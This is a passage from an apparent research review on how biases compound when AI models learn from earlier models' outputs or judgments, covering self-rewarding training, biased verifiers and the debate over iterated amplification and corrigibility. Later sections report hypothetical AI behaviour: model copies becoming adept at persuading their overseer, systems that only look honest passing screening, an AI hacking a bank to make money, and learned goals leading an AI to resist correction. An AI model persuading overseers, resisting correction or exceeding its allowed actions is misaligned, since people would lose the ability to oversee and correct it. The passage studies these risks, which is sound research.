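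With activity photographs, δ was too large for the bound to help. Women made up about 70 per cent of the people in one group of activities, but the first model predicted women in 90 per cent of cases. Five times this 20-point error is 100 points, so the bound ruled out nothing. After 16 rounds, the model predicted women in 97 per cent of cases when models supplied 80 per cent of the labels, and in 95 per cent when they supplied half. In activities where men were the majority, its predictions shifted towards men.

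The way a model chose its output had a large effect on stability. Taori and Hashimoto had GPT-2 complete sentences and counted quotation marks, a sign of repetitive text. Over 13 rounds, the average per completion rose from 0.4 to 0.6 when the model sampled its words. With beam search, a method that looks for the most likely completion, it rose from 2.5 to 5.7, exceeding their estimate of the bound.

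Deliberate overfitting brought the final figure under beam search down to 0.8. A model that has memorised varied examples reproduces some of their variety even when it always picks the most likely text. But overfitting also raised perplexity, a measure of how badly the model predicts new text, from 32 to 599.

The theorem assumes that the distribution of inputs never changes. Iterated amplification is supposed to progress to harder questions, where δ could be larger.

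### Ten generations of language

In *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) ran a longer experiment on LLaMA-2-7B and Mistral-7B. In each of ten generations, the latest model wrote 50,000 passages, and the researchers fine-tuned the original base model on them. Only the text carried information from one generation to the next. Starting each generation from the same base model matches the theory's assumption that every learner starts with the same prior.

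Their main measure was compositional structure, meaning how closely similarity in the form of sentences follows similarity in their meaning. "Mary gave a book to John" and "The teacher gave a prize to the student" have the same form and parallel meanings, so such pairs raise the score. The researchers compared three ways of choosing the training text:

- They kept all of the passages.
- They kept a random 70 per cent.
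- They kept the best 70 per cent, as scored by the larger LLaMA-2-13B. It tested whether a reader could answer questions from a passage, whether the passage was consistent and whether it survived summarising.

For LLaMA-2-7B, the structure score developed as follows:

| Generation | All passages | Best 70% |
|---|---|---|
| Original text | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| 1 | 0.43 | 0.44 |
| 3 | 0.47 | 0.49 |
| 5 | 0.44 | 0.51 |
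| 7 | 0.38 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0.31 | 0.48 |

When training used a random 70 per cent of the text, the score ended at 0.33, about the same as with no filter. Dropping text did not help unless the text to drop was chosen by quality.

With the passages scored, repeated rounds helped the model. After ten generations, structure was still above its starting level. Accuracy on a separate test of generalising to new sentences had risen from 34 to 41 per cent, whereas without a filter it fell to 21 per cent. But the score had begun to slip after generation 5, so the improvement may not last. The evaluator was larger than the model it judged, and could contribute knowledge that the loop lacked.

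Without a filter, both kinds of damage appeared together. The diversity of the rarest sentence constructions fell to 32 per cent of its original level, compared with 88 per cent for the most common ones. The share of regular forms in a set of English verbs rose throughout, from 0.62 to 0.87. With the quality filter, the share still rose, but only to 0.71. A filter can therefore preserve one property while a bias in another continues to grow.

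The rise and fall in structure seems to conflict with the steady amplification that Ren and colleagues predict. Guo and colleagues suggest the difference arises because fine-tuning reorganises a model in ways that learning from a prompt doesn't. The two results may also be compatible without this explanation, because the theory predicts a steady rise in the prior probability of the whole hypothesis, and any single feature of it could rise and then fall.

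The experiment used five random seeds per condition and measured sentence structure only in English. The pattern was similar in Mistral-7B, where structure peaked at 0.48 in generation 3 and the quality filter kept it at 0.47 in generation 10. Neither model had an overseer with a planted bias, so the results concern the models' own tendencies.

### What a fresh judgment in every round changes

Unlike these loops, iterated amplification has an overseer who works out new answers with the model's help in every round. The loop in *Data Feedback Loops* comes closest, because people keep labelling some of the data. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) shows that such a source of new data can matter a great deal. In its analysis, a model trained entirely on synthetic data need not collapse if the data come only from stable sources.

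H could supply some of this stability if H's standards don't change over the rounds, but a biased overseer can be as stable as an unbiased one. Taori and Hashimoto's limit applies to the distance from the human labels, so a bias in those labels would persist even if δ were zero.

Unlike ordinary human labels, H's answers also depend on X. In a feedback loop with m human-labeled and k model-labeled examples, the model's bias passes into the new training data with a weight of k/(m + k), which is below 1 as long as people label some of the data. But in iterated amplification, H can use the same faulty subanswer several times. In the permutation puzzle, the shortfall more than doubled each round even though the forgetful overseer took part in every one.

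## When a biased overseer selects what the next model learns

When H stops writing the answers X learns from and instead chooses among answers X has written, repeating one small misjudgment in every round can make a bias grow. This can happen even if H never uses a faulty answer twice.

Suppose X drafts reports on transit designs, and half of the drafts praise the architect. H selects the drafts that will train the next model, approving 84 per cent of those with praise and 76 per cent of equally good drafts without it. Among the approved drafts, the odds of praise are 84 to 76, or 1.105 to 1, so 52.5 per cent contain praise. If the next model learns this share exactly, H's selection multiplies the odds by 1.105 again. After 30 rounds the odds are about 20 to 1, and 95 per cent of the drafts praise the architect, although H is no more biased than at the start.

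In general, let r(x) be the reward a judge gives output x, and let p_t(x) be the probability that the model in round t produces it. Selection often has the effect

p_(t+1)(x) ∝ p_t(x)·e^r(x).

H's preference for praise corresponds to a reward of 0.1, because e^0.1 is 1.105. The calculated results below include a case in which H writes the drafts and praises the architect in 52.5 per cent of them.

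| Rounds | Odds multiplied by | Selection, starting at 50% | Selection, starting at 1% | Imitation of H |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.105 | 52.5% | 1.1% | 52.5% |
| 10 | 2.7 | 73% | 2.7% | 52.5% |
| 30 | 20 | 95% | 17% | 52.5% |
| 60 | 403 | 99.8% | 80% | 52.5% |

Under imitation, the bias enters in the first round and then stays constant. In the simple model of compounding, let b be the logarithm of the odds of praise. Both loops add c = 0.1 to b in every round. Imitation has a gain of 0 because each model learns H's habit afresh, while selection has a gain of 1 because the candidates already carry the bias from all earlier rounds. If the original model wrote the candidates in every round, the probability of praise under selection would also stop at 52.5 per cent.

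Real quality compounds in the same way. If a sound argument earns 1 point more than an unsound one, the odds of a sound argument rise by a factor of 2.7 per round, much faster than the odds of praise. But drafts with praise still come to dominate among the sound ones, so the average draft can improve while the bias grows.

The 2018 system trained X by imitation. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* describes a related method where the overseer scores the agent's behaviour instead, which makes the loop closer to selection.

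### Repeated choice among several outputs

Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, proved what such a loop converges to. Their starting point was the image generator Midjourney, which offers four pictures per request. Users enlarge the one they like, and a public dataset collects the enlarged pictures. Their model of the process has three steps:

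1. The current model produces K outputs.
2. A person picks one of them, with probability proportional to e^r(x).
3. The next model trains on the picked outputs.

As K grows, the effect of one round approaches multiplying each output's probability by e^r(x), apart from a common scaling factor. A small K slows the process. For a small reward r, the log odds rise by about r(K − 1)/K per round, so praise would take about 60 rounds to reach 95 per cent with two candidates and about 40 with four.

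Ferbach and colleagues also link the loop to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to maximize reward minus a penalty, of strength β, for moving away from the starting model. The optimal model produces x with probability proportional to p₀(x)·e^(r(x)/β), so t rounds of selection with a large K are equivalent to RLHF with β = 1/t. Thirty rounds therefore have the same effect as a single round of RLHF with a thirtieth of the penalty strength that matches one round of selection.

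The loop stops changing only when all outputs earn the same reward. In each round, the average of e^r rises by at least

((K − 1)/K)·Var(e^r)/e^r*,

where r* is the highest reward the first model can reach. If the first model produces top-reward outputs with some probability, the chain converges to those outputs alone, in their original proportions. The size of a judge's bias therefore affects how fast the model changes, but only the ranking of outputs determines where it ends up. The proof assumes that the reward is bounded and never changes, and that each model learns the selected distribution perfectly.

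To illustrate the theory, Ferbach and colleagues repeatedly retrained an image generator on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes of picture. In each of ten rounds they generated 50,000 images and kept 2,500. When the reward was a classifier's probability that the image showed an airplane, the generator collapsed to airplanes. In another run they rewarded the classifier's confidence, whatever the class. The class proportions still became more and more unequal, because the classifier was more confident about some classes than others. An overseer who rewards clear, confident answers could similarly favour topics on which clear answers are easy to write.

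Mixing in reference data, such as real images, can keep the drift within limits. If the next training set contains λ selected outputs for every reference example, and λ is below 1/(K − 1), Ferbach and colleagues show that the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the reference data never exceeds

−log(1 − λ(K − 1)).

The simple model of compounding gives the same limit. Selection can make an output at most K times as common in one round. Let M(t) be the largest factor by which any output has become more common than in the reference data. Then M(t+1) is at most

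(λK/(1 + λ))·M(t) + 1/(1 + λ).

The gain is K times the selected share of the data, so it is below 1 only if that share is below 1/K. With two candidates (K = 2) and a third of the data selected, no output can become more than twice as common as in the reference data. In the classifier-confidence experiment, adding two real images for every selected one kept the classes roughly equal, and the average reward still rose before levelling off.

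The bound covers the worst case, and a weak bias does less damage. With many candidates and a reward of 0.1 for praise, the calculated share settles at 52.5 per cent if half of the data are reference drafts with an even split, and at 69 per cent if only a tenth are. Hostile selection is harder to offset. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025) reports that a limited amount of real data failed to protect a CIFAR-10 generator from people who selected images to mislead it.

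Assuming a fixed reward also oversimplifies iterated amplification, because H's judgments depend on X's subanswers. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (2026) analyses loops in which the model changes its users' preferences. This influence affects where the loop can settle, and the preferences may drift.

### Judges with a target

Selection doesn't always push a model to an extreme. Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, studied a verifier that accepts or rejects a model's outputs according to its own estimate of the truth. The task is linear regression, with true coefficients θ* and a verifier whose estimate is θ_c. The verifier accepts a generated example (x, y) if

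|y − xᵀθ_c| ≤ s‖x‖ + σ_c,

where s sets how strict it is and σ_c allows for noise. The distance between θ* and θ_c is the verifier's bias.

One round of filtering can improve the model even if the verifier is somewhat biased, because the random error it removes can outweigh the bias it adds. Over many rounds, the bias matters more. Yi and colleagues prove that the expected squared distance between the model and θ_c shrinks by a constant factor per round, apart from sampling noise. If the number of accepted examples grows without limit from round to round, the model converges to θ_c. A stricter verifier makes the model converge faster, but to the same point.

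With an unbiased verifier, the model converges to the truth. With a slightly biased one, it improves at first and then levels off or gets worse. With a strongly biased one, it gets worse. A developer who stopped after a few rounds could mistake the early gains for evidence that the verifier is unbiased.

Under this verifier the model's bias stops at the verifier's own, whereas in the praise example it keeps growing. The difference is whether the judge's reward peaks at a particular value or keeps rising in one direction. Suppose a model's estimates of a yearly maintenance cost form a bell curve around the true 10 million, with a standard deviation of 1 million. One judge gives 0.1 points more for every million by which an estimate is lower. Reweighting by e^r then lowers the average estimate by 0.1 million per round, to 7 million after 30 rounds, and it keeps falling, so the model's error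 grows larger than any error the judge holds. Another judge believes the cost is 9 million and deducts 0.05 times the squared distance, in millions, from that figure. After 30 rounds the average is 9.25 million, and it never falls below 9 million, so the model's error never exceeds the judge's.

In a 60-round simulation with a biased verifier, the estimates converged to the verifier's values, as the theorem predicts. Yi and colleagues also trained an image generator on 500 handwritten digits and then for 40 rounds on its own output, keeping the 10 per cent that a discriminator rated most realistic. With a discriminator trained on 60,000 real images, the generator's error score on a standard measure fell to 21.2, close to the 17.6 of a generator trained on all the real images. With weaker discriminators, the generator stopped improving early or got worse. In a further test on news summaries,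 they used the human-written summaries to select the training data, so the test shows the benefit of a good verifier but not the effect of a biased one.

The theorem applies when one correct set of coefficients exists and the inputs follow a special arrangement. Yi and colleagues point out that language may have no single true model. The condition that the accepted data keep growing may also matter in practice. *Spend Wisely* (2025) reports that when every round used the same amount of data, models improved and then declined, even though a reward model filtered the data. It also reports that performance mostly trended upward when the amount of data grew over the rounds.

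### How bad a verifier can be

Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Model Collapse*, give a threshold for a single round of filtering in two-way classification. A generator labels a fraction p of the examples wrongly. The verifier keeps a correctly labelled example with probability φ and a wrongly labelled one with probability ψ. With unlimited data, the trained model is perfectly accurate if p is below

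p* = 1/(1 + ψ/φ),

and always wrong if p is above it. The reason is that the kept data contain (1 − p)φ correct labels for every pψ wrong ones, and correct labels are in the majority exactly when p is below p*.

An imperfect verifier can therefore be good enough. One that keeps 90 per cent of the correct labels and 30 per cent of the wrong ones has a threshold of 0.75. But a systematic bias can make the same verifier much worse on one kind of question. Suppose it keeps 40 per cent of the correct labels and 80 per cent of the wrong ones on questions about maintenance costs. The threshold for these questions alone would be one third. A generator that errs on 40 per cent of them would therefore train a successor that errs on all of them, if the successor can distinguish them from other questions. In a repeated loop where each model reproduces the frequencies in its data, the odds of an error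 would double every round, because ψ/φ is 2. This is the same reweighting as in the praise example, with a much larger reward.

The theorem assumes that the verifier judges each example independently. Feng and colleagues tested the threshold in more realistic tasks and found that p* predicted performance well. When Llama-2 generated news summaries, a Llama-3 model selected training data from them hardly better than chance, even though it wrote better summaries itself. Training on the summaries to which Llama-2 assigned the highest probability produced a model better than the original. Feng and colleagues suggest that Llama-2 selected examples that were easy to learn, and note that it could choose from more news articles than it had seen in training.

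In a mathematical task, having a model select from its own solutions did not improve accuracy. The model generated 50 solutions per problem, and at least one was correct for 60.4 per cent of the problems. The solution to which it assigned the highest probability was correct for only 19.2 per cent, slightly fewer than the 20.2 per cent it got right when it generated a single solution.

### When the model judges its own output

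If the model being trained is also the judge, its bias as a judge can change during training. In a post on supervising AI systems that improve other AI systems, Quintin Pope gives the example of a model with a slight bias against a demographic group. Its developers use it to remove "factually implausible" texts from its successor's training data. The model is more likely to remove texts that are favourable to the group, so the successor is more biased, and the successor then filters the data for the next model. Pope argues that this could happen but gives no measurements.

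Let b again be the logarithm of the odds of some feature, and suppose that the model's reward for the feature is κ times b. Then

b(t+1) = (1 + κ)·b(t),

so the gain is above 1. A fixed judge adds the same amount in every round, but this judge adds more as the bias grows. With κ = 0.1, a feature that starts at 52.5 per cent reaches only 56 per cent after 10 rounds, then 85 per cent after 30 and practically 100 per cent after 50. A fixed judge with a reward of 0.1 would take it to 75 per cent in the first 10 rounds, but the self-judging loop overtakes it after about 39. Early tests could therefore make the self-judging loop look like the safer of the two.

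*Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) analyses a form of self-reward that fits this equation closely. The model's score for a response is the logarithm of the probability it gives that response. Reweighting by this score has the same effect as sampling at a temperature below 1 in every round, so likely answers become more likely, whether or not they are right.

In *Pride and Prejudice*, Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2024) measured how far language models overrate their own work. A model translated a text, then criticised and revised its translation, keeping a revision only if it gave the new version a higher score. They defined bias as the model's score minus the true score, where both scores range from −25 to 0. For Yoruba-to-English translations, a graduate student supplied the true scores for 50 outputs at the start and 50 after ten revision steps.

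| Model | Bias at the start | Bias after 10 steps |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 8.1 | 14.6 |
| GPT-3.5 | 19.6 | 21.9 |
| Gemini | 9.6 | 17.6 |

Human scores for the translations did not measurably improve, so the bias grew because the models' own scores rose. The models did make the text more fluent. They also seemed to favor their own style. When they paraphrased another system's translations without trying to improve them, they overrated the paraphrases more than the originals.

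Part of this growth would occur even with an unbiased judge. If a judge's scores contain random error, the highest-scoring output is likely to be one that the judge happened to overrate, so selection produces a systematic overestimate that grows with the number of candidates. When Xu and colleagues had LLaMA2-7B pick the best of its own translations, the bias was 8.8 with one candidate, 14.1 with four and 20.9 with 32. Training would pass on the overestimate from random error mainly if the overrated outputs had something in common, such as a style.

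These tests changed the text, not the weights, so they show bias growing within one task rather than from one model to the next.

### Training on self-assigned rewards

In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) did retrain the model. They first trained Llama 2 70B on human-written answers and on examples of how to grade answers. In each later round, the model wrote four responses to each prompt and scored them out of 5. They then used DPO to train it to prefer its highest-scoring response to its lowest-scoring one.

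| | First model | Second model | Third model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with human rankings of pairs | 78.7% | 80.4% | 81.7% |
| Win rate against GPT-4 Turbo | 9.9% | 15.4% | 20.4% |
| Average response length | 1,092 | 1,552 | 2,552 |

By these measures, the model became a better judge and a better writer, but its responses also more than doubled in length. GPT-4 judged the comparisons in the table, and Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that length may have contributed to the wins, since judges tend to rate longer answers higher. Human comparisons on 50 prompts also favoured the later models, but the researchers did the judging themselves.

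Length grew by 42 per cent and then by 64 per cent. The faster growth could reflect a gain above 1 or heavier training, since the last round used 6,942 preference pairs, compared with 3,964 in the round before. The rising agreement with human rankings doesn't rule out a bias towards length, because a judge can improve on average and still favour the longer of two equally good answers.

A separate judge can produce the same growth. *Iterative Length-Regularized Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) used an external reward model in every round. By the third round, responses were about three times as long as GPT-4's, and the length-corrected win rate was far below the raw one. A length penalty largely prevented this. The penalty works because the bias is known and easy to measure, which may not be true of an overseer's habit of underrating maintenance costs.

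In other experiments, models stopped improving after two or three rounds. In *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards* (2024), a Llama-3 model that judged its own responses had a length-corrected win rate of 20.3 per cent after one round, 21.8 after two and 16.9 after three. The paper suggests that using the same prompts in every round may have contributed to the decline.

In *CREAM*, Wang, He and colleagues (2024) attribute such declines to bias that accumulates in the model's rewards. Their models, with about 7 billion parameters, are too small to score responses well when asked, so they instead rank responses by how much training has already raised each one's probability. This ranking tends to reinforce whatever earlier rounds taught. The table gives Llama-2's average accuracy on five benchmarks.

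| Judge | Before | After 1 round | After 2 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model itself | 49.4% | 48.0% | 40.1% |
| The model itself, with a consistency check | 49.4% | 48.8% | 50.5% |
| An external reward model | 49.4% | 58.9% | 59.4% |

The external judge also had access to correct answers from the benchmarks' training data, so the last row is closer to an upper limit than a fair comparison. Self-judging did little harm to Llama-3, whose accuracy went from 80.2 to 81.0 and then 80.7 per cent.

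The consistency check compares how the current model and its predecessor rank the same responses. If they agree on a fraction C of the response pairs, training gives weight C to the current ranking and 1 − C to its reverse. Preferences that change from round to round therefore have little effect.

Accumulated bias is a hypothesis here, and some of the evidence suggests a different problem. Without the check, successive versions of Llama-3 ranked only 39 and 46 per cent of the pairs the same way, below the 50 per cent expected by chance. A judge with a steady bias should agree with its predecessor much more often. These numbers fit unstable judgments better than a growing bias, although they don't explain the decline of Llama-2, which was the largest. The check would miss a bias that both versions share, because it gives a ranking full weight when they agree perfectly.

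Meta-Rewarding, a later method, also trains the judge. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), one model writes the responses, grades them and grades its own grading, with a separate mechanism to counter length bias. Since the same model does all three, a bias in how it evaluates grading could still go unnoticed.

### Model feedback in practice

Developers have used model feedback in training for several years. In Constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, a language model judges responses, and its judgments train a reward model that guides reinforcement learning. As Yuan and colleagues point out, this reward model is separate and stays fixed, so within one training run it resembles the judge with a constant reward. This becomes a feedback loop only if the trained model or a descendant supplies the judgments for the next generation. Yi and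 colleagues describe filtering generated data as a core part of current pipelines and name DeepSeek-Coder, a family of programming models, as an example.

People's choices enter training data in a similar way. Ferbach and colleagues cite LAION-Aesthetics, a widely used image collection filtered by a reward model trained on human ratings. According to the documentation of those ratings, the raters were mostly from Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic societies. If later generators train on such collections and people who share the raters' tastes select from their output, each generation would reinforce those tastes.

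None of these accounts gives the share of a current commercial model's training data that an earlier model selected, or measures how much of a judge's bias the next model inherited. The reweighting formula predicts which way such a bias would move, but how fast the bias moves depends on the strength of selection, the number of rounds and the amount of other data in the mix.

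## Whether an amplified overseer would notice and correct its own biases

People sometimes notice and correct their own mistakes unprompted. An estimator who sees that the last five tram lines all cost more than forecast may raise the next forecast. If H and the copies of X corrected themselves in a similar way in every round, a bias could shrink even though the loop has no external objective. Christiano's case for iterated amplification rests partly on this hope.

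### The argument that small errors repair themselves

Christiano made the argument in *Corrigibility* (2017). In his broad sense of the word, an AI system is corrigible if it helps people find out whether they built the right system, correct its mistakes, stay informed about its behaviour and remain in control. The argument has four steps:

1. An agent normally prefers to build successors that share its own preferences. If it has a distorted version of the overseer's preferences, the distortion persists and later agents may add to it.
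2. A corrigible agent prefers successors that share the overseer's preferences. It can have this aim while knowing those preferences only roughly, because it can easily predict that the overseer would want the approximation to improve.
3. When it helps to build a successor, it therefore tries to reduce the distortion.
4. The successor is closer to the overseer's preferences and also corrigible, so the improvement continues.

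Christiano calls this a broad basin of attraction, meaning that many starting points lead to the same acceptable result. He compares the process to walking along the bottom of a ravine, where a small misstep does no lasting harm, rather than along a balance beam. In the simple model of compounding, he expects a gain below 1 for small errors.

He applies the same idea to amplification. The values of H and many copies of X working together may drift away from those of H alone. The team will keep trying to correct this drift as long as it isn't large enough to destroy corrigibility. An agent doesn't need a detailed model of H to predict that people want a machine to stop when they press the off button, or that they don't want it to lie to them. An agent that accepts correction only because it shares its overseer's long-term goals is more fragile, since a slight difference in goals would turn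 the two into adversaries.

Christiano called his argument "not at all formal". He accepted that some small changes to an agent would take it out of the basin, and that learned corrigibility does not protect against a model failing on unfamiliar inputs. The agent also may not start in the basin. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2026) points out that many partly learned goals give an AI a reason to avoid further changes to them, and proposes a method for turning nearly any goal into one that accepts such changes.

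### What the argument needs from the overseer

In this argument, corrigibility moves X toward the overseer's preferences, so it protects more directly against drift away from H than against H's own bias. If X has begun to underrate maintenance costs and H has not, a corrigible X would help H find and fix the fault. If H underrates them too, matching H's estimates more closely would not make X's estimates more accurate. H presumably wants accurate estimates, and a corrigible X would help improve them, but only once someone suspects they are wrong.

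H can therefore correct a bias only if H can see it on reflection, with whatever help the copies provide, and still wants to correct it. An H who habitually underrates costs would want to correct the habit but might not be able to see it. If H believes that all critics of tram projects argue in bad faith, H won't want to correct that belief, because it leads H to dismiss the people who would point it out.

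A small extension of the simple model shows how much these conditions matter. Let b(t) be the bias after t rounds, on a scale where 1 is the level at which H stops correcting it altogether. Without correction, suppose each round multiplies the bias by 1.1. H removes a fraction r of it in every round, and this fraction falls as the bias grows:

b(t+1) = 1.1·(1 − r)·b(t), with r = 0.3·(1 − b(t)) and never below zero.

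The bias shrinks if it starts below about 0.70 and grows if it starts above that. For a bias that H can't see, r is zero at every size.

| Bias | At the start | After 5 rounds | After 10 rounds | After 20 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visible, below the threshold | 0.60 | 0.47 | 0.28 | 0.04 |
| Visible, above the threshold | 0.80 | 1.06 | 1.7 | 4.4 |
| Invisible | 0.10 | 0.16 | 0.26 | 0.67 |

These numbers are invented for illustration. The first row reproduces Christiano's basin of attraction. The last row shows an exception, in which a bias that starts at a sixth of the size ends up much larger because nobody corrects it.

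### Whether good intentions carry over to the whole team

Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) doubted that a large team would inherit its members' intentions. MIRI published his *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal* in 2018, with Christiano's replies.

Yudkowsky starts from John Searle's Chinese room, a thought experiment in which a person who knows no Chinese produces sensible Chinese replies by following written rules. The person's own tastes don't influence the room's replies. Yudkowsky argues that each team member's good intentions can likewise affect only what that member understands. If each member works for a single day and sees a small piece of the problem, the team might carry out a plan that nobody in it understands well enough to judge.

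Christiano replied that he didn't assume good parts always make a good whole. He thought misalignment arose from particular kinds of optimisation, such as a search for whatever wins approval. He wanted to start with weak agents that do no such optimisation, combine them without introducing any, and repeat. He agreed that well-meaning agents could still carry out harmful optimisation together. He thought the real disagreement was about how far thinking can be split into parts, and he hoped experiments would settle it.

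This reply deals with harmful goals better than with ordinary bias. The forgetful overseer in the permutation puzzle more than doubled its shortfall in every round without optimising for anything. In a tree of questions about a transit system, one person might see the cost of rails and another the cost of depots, while the person at the top sees only a total. Each estimate could look reasonable on its own, and nobody would be able to notice that the estimates all err in the same direction.

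Yudkowsky also asks how the system could detect whether it is improving. He imagines a network that chooses somewhat better Go moves the longer it runs, and a second network trained to jump straight to the first one's later state. If the first network's moves stop improving with more time, repeating this process won't keep improving play, because the system has no outside score showing who is winning. Christiano accepts that amplification can do no better than letting a human think for an unlimited time, but he doesn't consider this a strong objection because he expects people to converge eventually on good enough answers.

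Whether an amplified overseer would correct its own biases depends a lot on whether more thinking is enough to reveal them. Some biases would probably disappear with enough thought, such as a habitual arithmetic error or a double standard that becomes obvious when two cases are compared. Correcting others may require facts that the overseer can't get by thinking. For example, someone who has never seen a tram system's maintenance bill could think about the cost of trams for years and still be wrong.

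Yudkowsky's third objection is that a model people can't tell from H could still differ from H in any way they can't detect, whereas a model that behaved exactly like H but was slightly less intelligent would probably keep H's good intentions. Christiano agreed that perfect imitation is implausible and said he relies on two other tools. The first is informed oversight, in which a stronger agent examines how a weaker one reached its decision, perhaps by sharing weights with it. The second is techniques for finding or ruling out situations where a model would behave badly. He wrote that if either proved impossible, he would be largely convinced that his approach was doomed.

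Both tools are better at detecting when a model departs from its overseer than at detecting a fault the model and overseer share. In iterated amplification, the stronger agent consists of H and copies of X. If the copies have the same bias as the model under inspection, they may judge its reasoning to be sound.

### When the helpers share the bias

H depends on copies of X to summarise evidence and predict the results of decisions. In *Problems with Amplification/Distillation* (2018), Stuart Armstrong argues that this gives the copies great influence over H, even if they never lie. A true summary can mislead by what it emphasises. If the copies can sway H and share a bias or preference, they don't need to coordinate. Voting among them wouldn't help, since they would agree.

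Armstrong describes how such influence could grow without anyone intending it. H asks several copies for a plan and stops as soon as one produces something appealing. Distillation then favours whatever leads most quickly to H's acceptance. After a few more rounds, the copies may have become extremely good at winning H over, and H can investigate only by using those same copies. Screening them for signs of corruption could make matters worse, because it favours copies that look honest, whether or not they are. Armstrong compares the process to a random walk guided at each step by imperfect local criteria.

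A commenter replied that the critique left out corrigibility. The copies are supposed to help the user and keep the user in control, rather than pursue values of their own, and this disposition might survive larger errors than a learned set of values would. The same commenter warned that this advantage could be "a mirage", and that it depends on H being corrigible, so it would be lost if H were a religious fanatic.

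Armstrong wasn't persuaded, partly because human values are inconsistent and corrigibility doesn't resolve the inconsistencies. Christiano said he didn't immediately see why inconsistent values would be a problem. Armstrong then argued in *The limits of corrigibility* (2018) that even making an AI's answers informative or accurate is an unsolved problem. Christiano agreed that corrigibility, if it is a useful concept at all, had "definitely not been pinned down yet", and that no known training method could be trusted to produce it.

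Christiano had already invited such criticism in *Prize for probable problems* (2018), where he offered $10,000 for the best evidence that his approach was doomed and listed obstacles he thought might be fatal. Some kinds of error might be "amplified by amplification" and hard to control. Corrigibility might be incoherent or too hard to learn, it might not make the system as tolerant of mistakes as he hoped, or amplification might fail to preserve it. The last possibility would directly undo the argument from *Corrigibility*, because the mechanism for repairing errors would itself degrade over the rounds.

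Eric Langlois explains in one of the winning comments how amplification could magnify a misjudgment. H can easily end up using the copies to search through actions, asking what each one would lead to and how good that outcome would be. If H misjudges some outcomes, the search tends to end at one that H overrates, as happens when a judge picks the best of many outputs.

Christiano's remedy for this sort of problem is to ask different questions. In a discussion with Wei Dai, he contrasts two ways of using a guess V about what the user values. H could ask which behaviour is best according to V, or ask what to do given that V is the best available guess. The second question allows the answer that someone should check with the user first, whereas the first takes V as settled. Likewise, when H asks for the fastest way to make toast, H should also ask about its drawbacks. For the transit system,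 H would ask what to do given that the maintenance figures are only estimates, and one possible answer is to have them checked. Christiano thought a team could probably phrase every question this way, but he wasn't sure.

### Whether small pieces leave enough to notice a bias

Splitting questions into small pieces protects the team's members from arguments that could corrupt them. In *Can corrigibility be learned safely?* (2018), Dai argues that it could also deprive them of the knowledge they need to be corrigible.

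People can't access much of what they know about helping each other through introspection. Dai expects that splitting tasks into small pieces will weaken people's ability to understand an ambiguous request or weigh a user's different wishes, just as it weakens a translator's skill. An overseer who sees only small pieces would take requests too literally, often without realising that they were ambiguous. Learning from larger pieces would preserve more of this knowledge but could expose the overseer to corrupting inputs. Getting the missing knowledge from other people doesn't avoid the dilemma, because they face it too.

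The objection matters for systematic bias because a bias is usually visible only across cases. An overseer who reads "What will maintenance cost?" with no further context can't see that the last twenty answers were all too low. William Saunders made the related point that limiting what each part sees may make it harder for the whole system to detect harmful inputs, and Langlois included this point in his entry for the prize.

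Christiano replied that a corrigible system doesn't have to be good at modelling people from the start. He hopes to find a core of reasoning that avoids harmful optimisation and becomes more competent with amplification, including at detecting ambiguity, though it may make mistakes in the meantime. Dai gave the example of an AI that hacks into a bank after its user asks it to make some money. Christiano classed this as a failure of competence, and thought it was easy enough to avoid and not nearly severe enough to take the system out of the basin of corrigibility.

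Dai then asked how an overseer who improvises a way of learning what people value could know the limits of that method, and suggested that the AI might make its own learning worse over time without realising it. Christiano conceded that recognising one's own errors may be hard, but saw no reason to predict a simple systematic error such as overconfidence. He also granted that even a successful core would leave open whether people can avoid "value drift over the process of deliberation".

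Dai and Christiano were partly talking about different things, and Dai later added a note that he had used "corrigibility" differently from Christiano. Christiano calls an AI "aligned" if it tries to do what its user wants, and such an AI can still be mistaken about the facts or about the user. An overseer's habit of underrating costs could therefore grow over many rounds even if the system stayed aligned in this sense. Christiano gave half of the prize money to Dai's post and the discussion around it.

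### People who judge alongside a biased system

The debate assumes that H's judgment stays at least good enough to recognise problems. Glickman and Sharot (2024), in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, tested what happens to people's judgment when they work with a biased system. Their main experiment passed a slight bias from people to a neural network and back to other people:

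1. Fifty participants each saw 100 arrays of 12 faces for half a second and judged whether the faces were, on average, more sad or more happy. Exactly half of the arrays were more sad, but participants chose "more sad" 53.1 per cent of the time.
2. The researchers trained an image-recognition network on these 5,000 answers. On new arrays, it chose "more sad" 65.3 per cent of the time.
3. Fifty new participants judged 300 arrays. After each answer, they saw the network's answer and could change their own.

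The third step measured bias by the participants' first answer to each array, which they gave before seeing the network's response. The share of "more sad" answers rose from 50.7 per cent in the first of six blocks to 61.4 per cent in the last. The participants had therefore learned to judge differently and were not merely copying the network.

The network exaggerated the bias because the labels were noisy. When the researchers started with correct labels and switched just enough to create a 3-point bias, the network reproduced a bias of exactly 3 points. When the labels were random with the same 3-point bias, it answered "more sad" every time. In other cases of distillation too, a slight bias grew most where the evidence was poor.

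Control groups separated the effect of the answers from the effect of believing that an AI had given them. To produce the human answers, another group of people studied the original participants' responses and then judged new arrays, as the network had done. They chose "more sad" 54.8 per cent of the time, about as often as the people they had learned from.

| Source of the answers | What participants believed | "More sad", first block | "More sad", last block | Changed their answer after a disagreement |
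|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network | AI | 50.7% | 61.4% | 33% |
| Network | Human | 50.5% | 55.3% | 17% |
| Human | AI | 49.0% | 54.6% | 32% |
| Human | Human | no significant change | no significant change | 11% |

People adopted a disagreeing answer at least about twice as often when they believed it came from an AI, and they learned the most bias when it really came from one.

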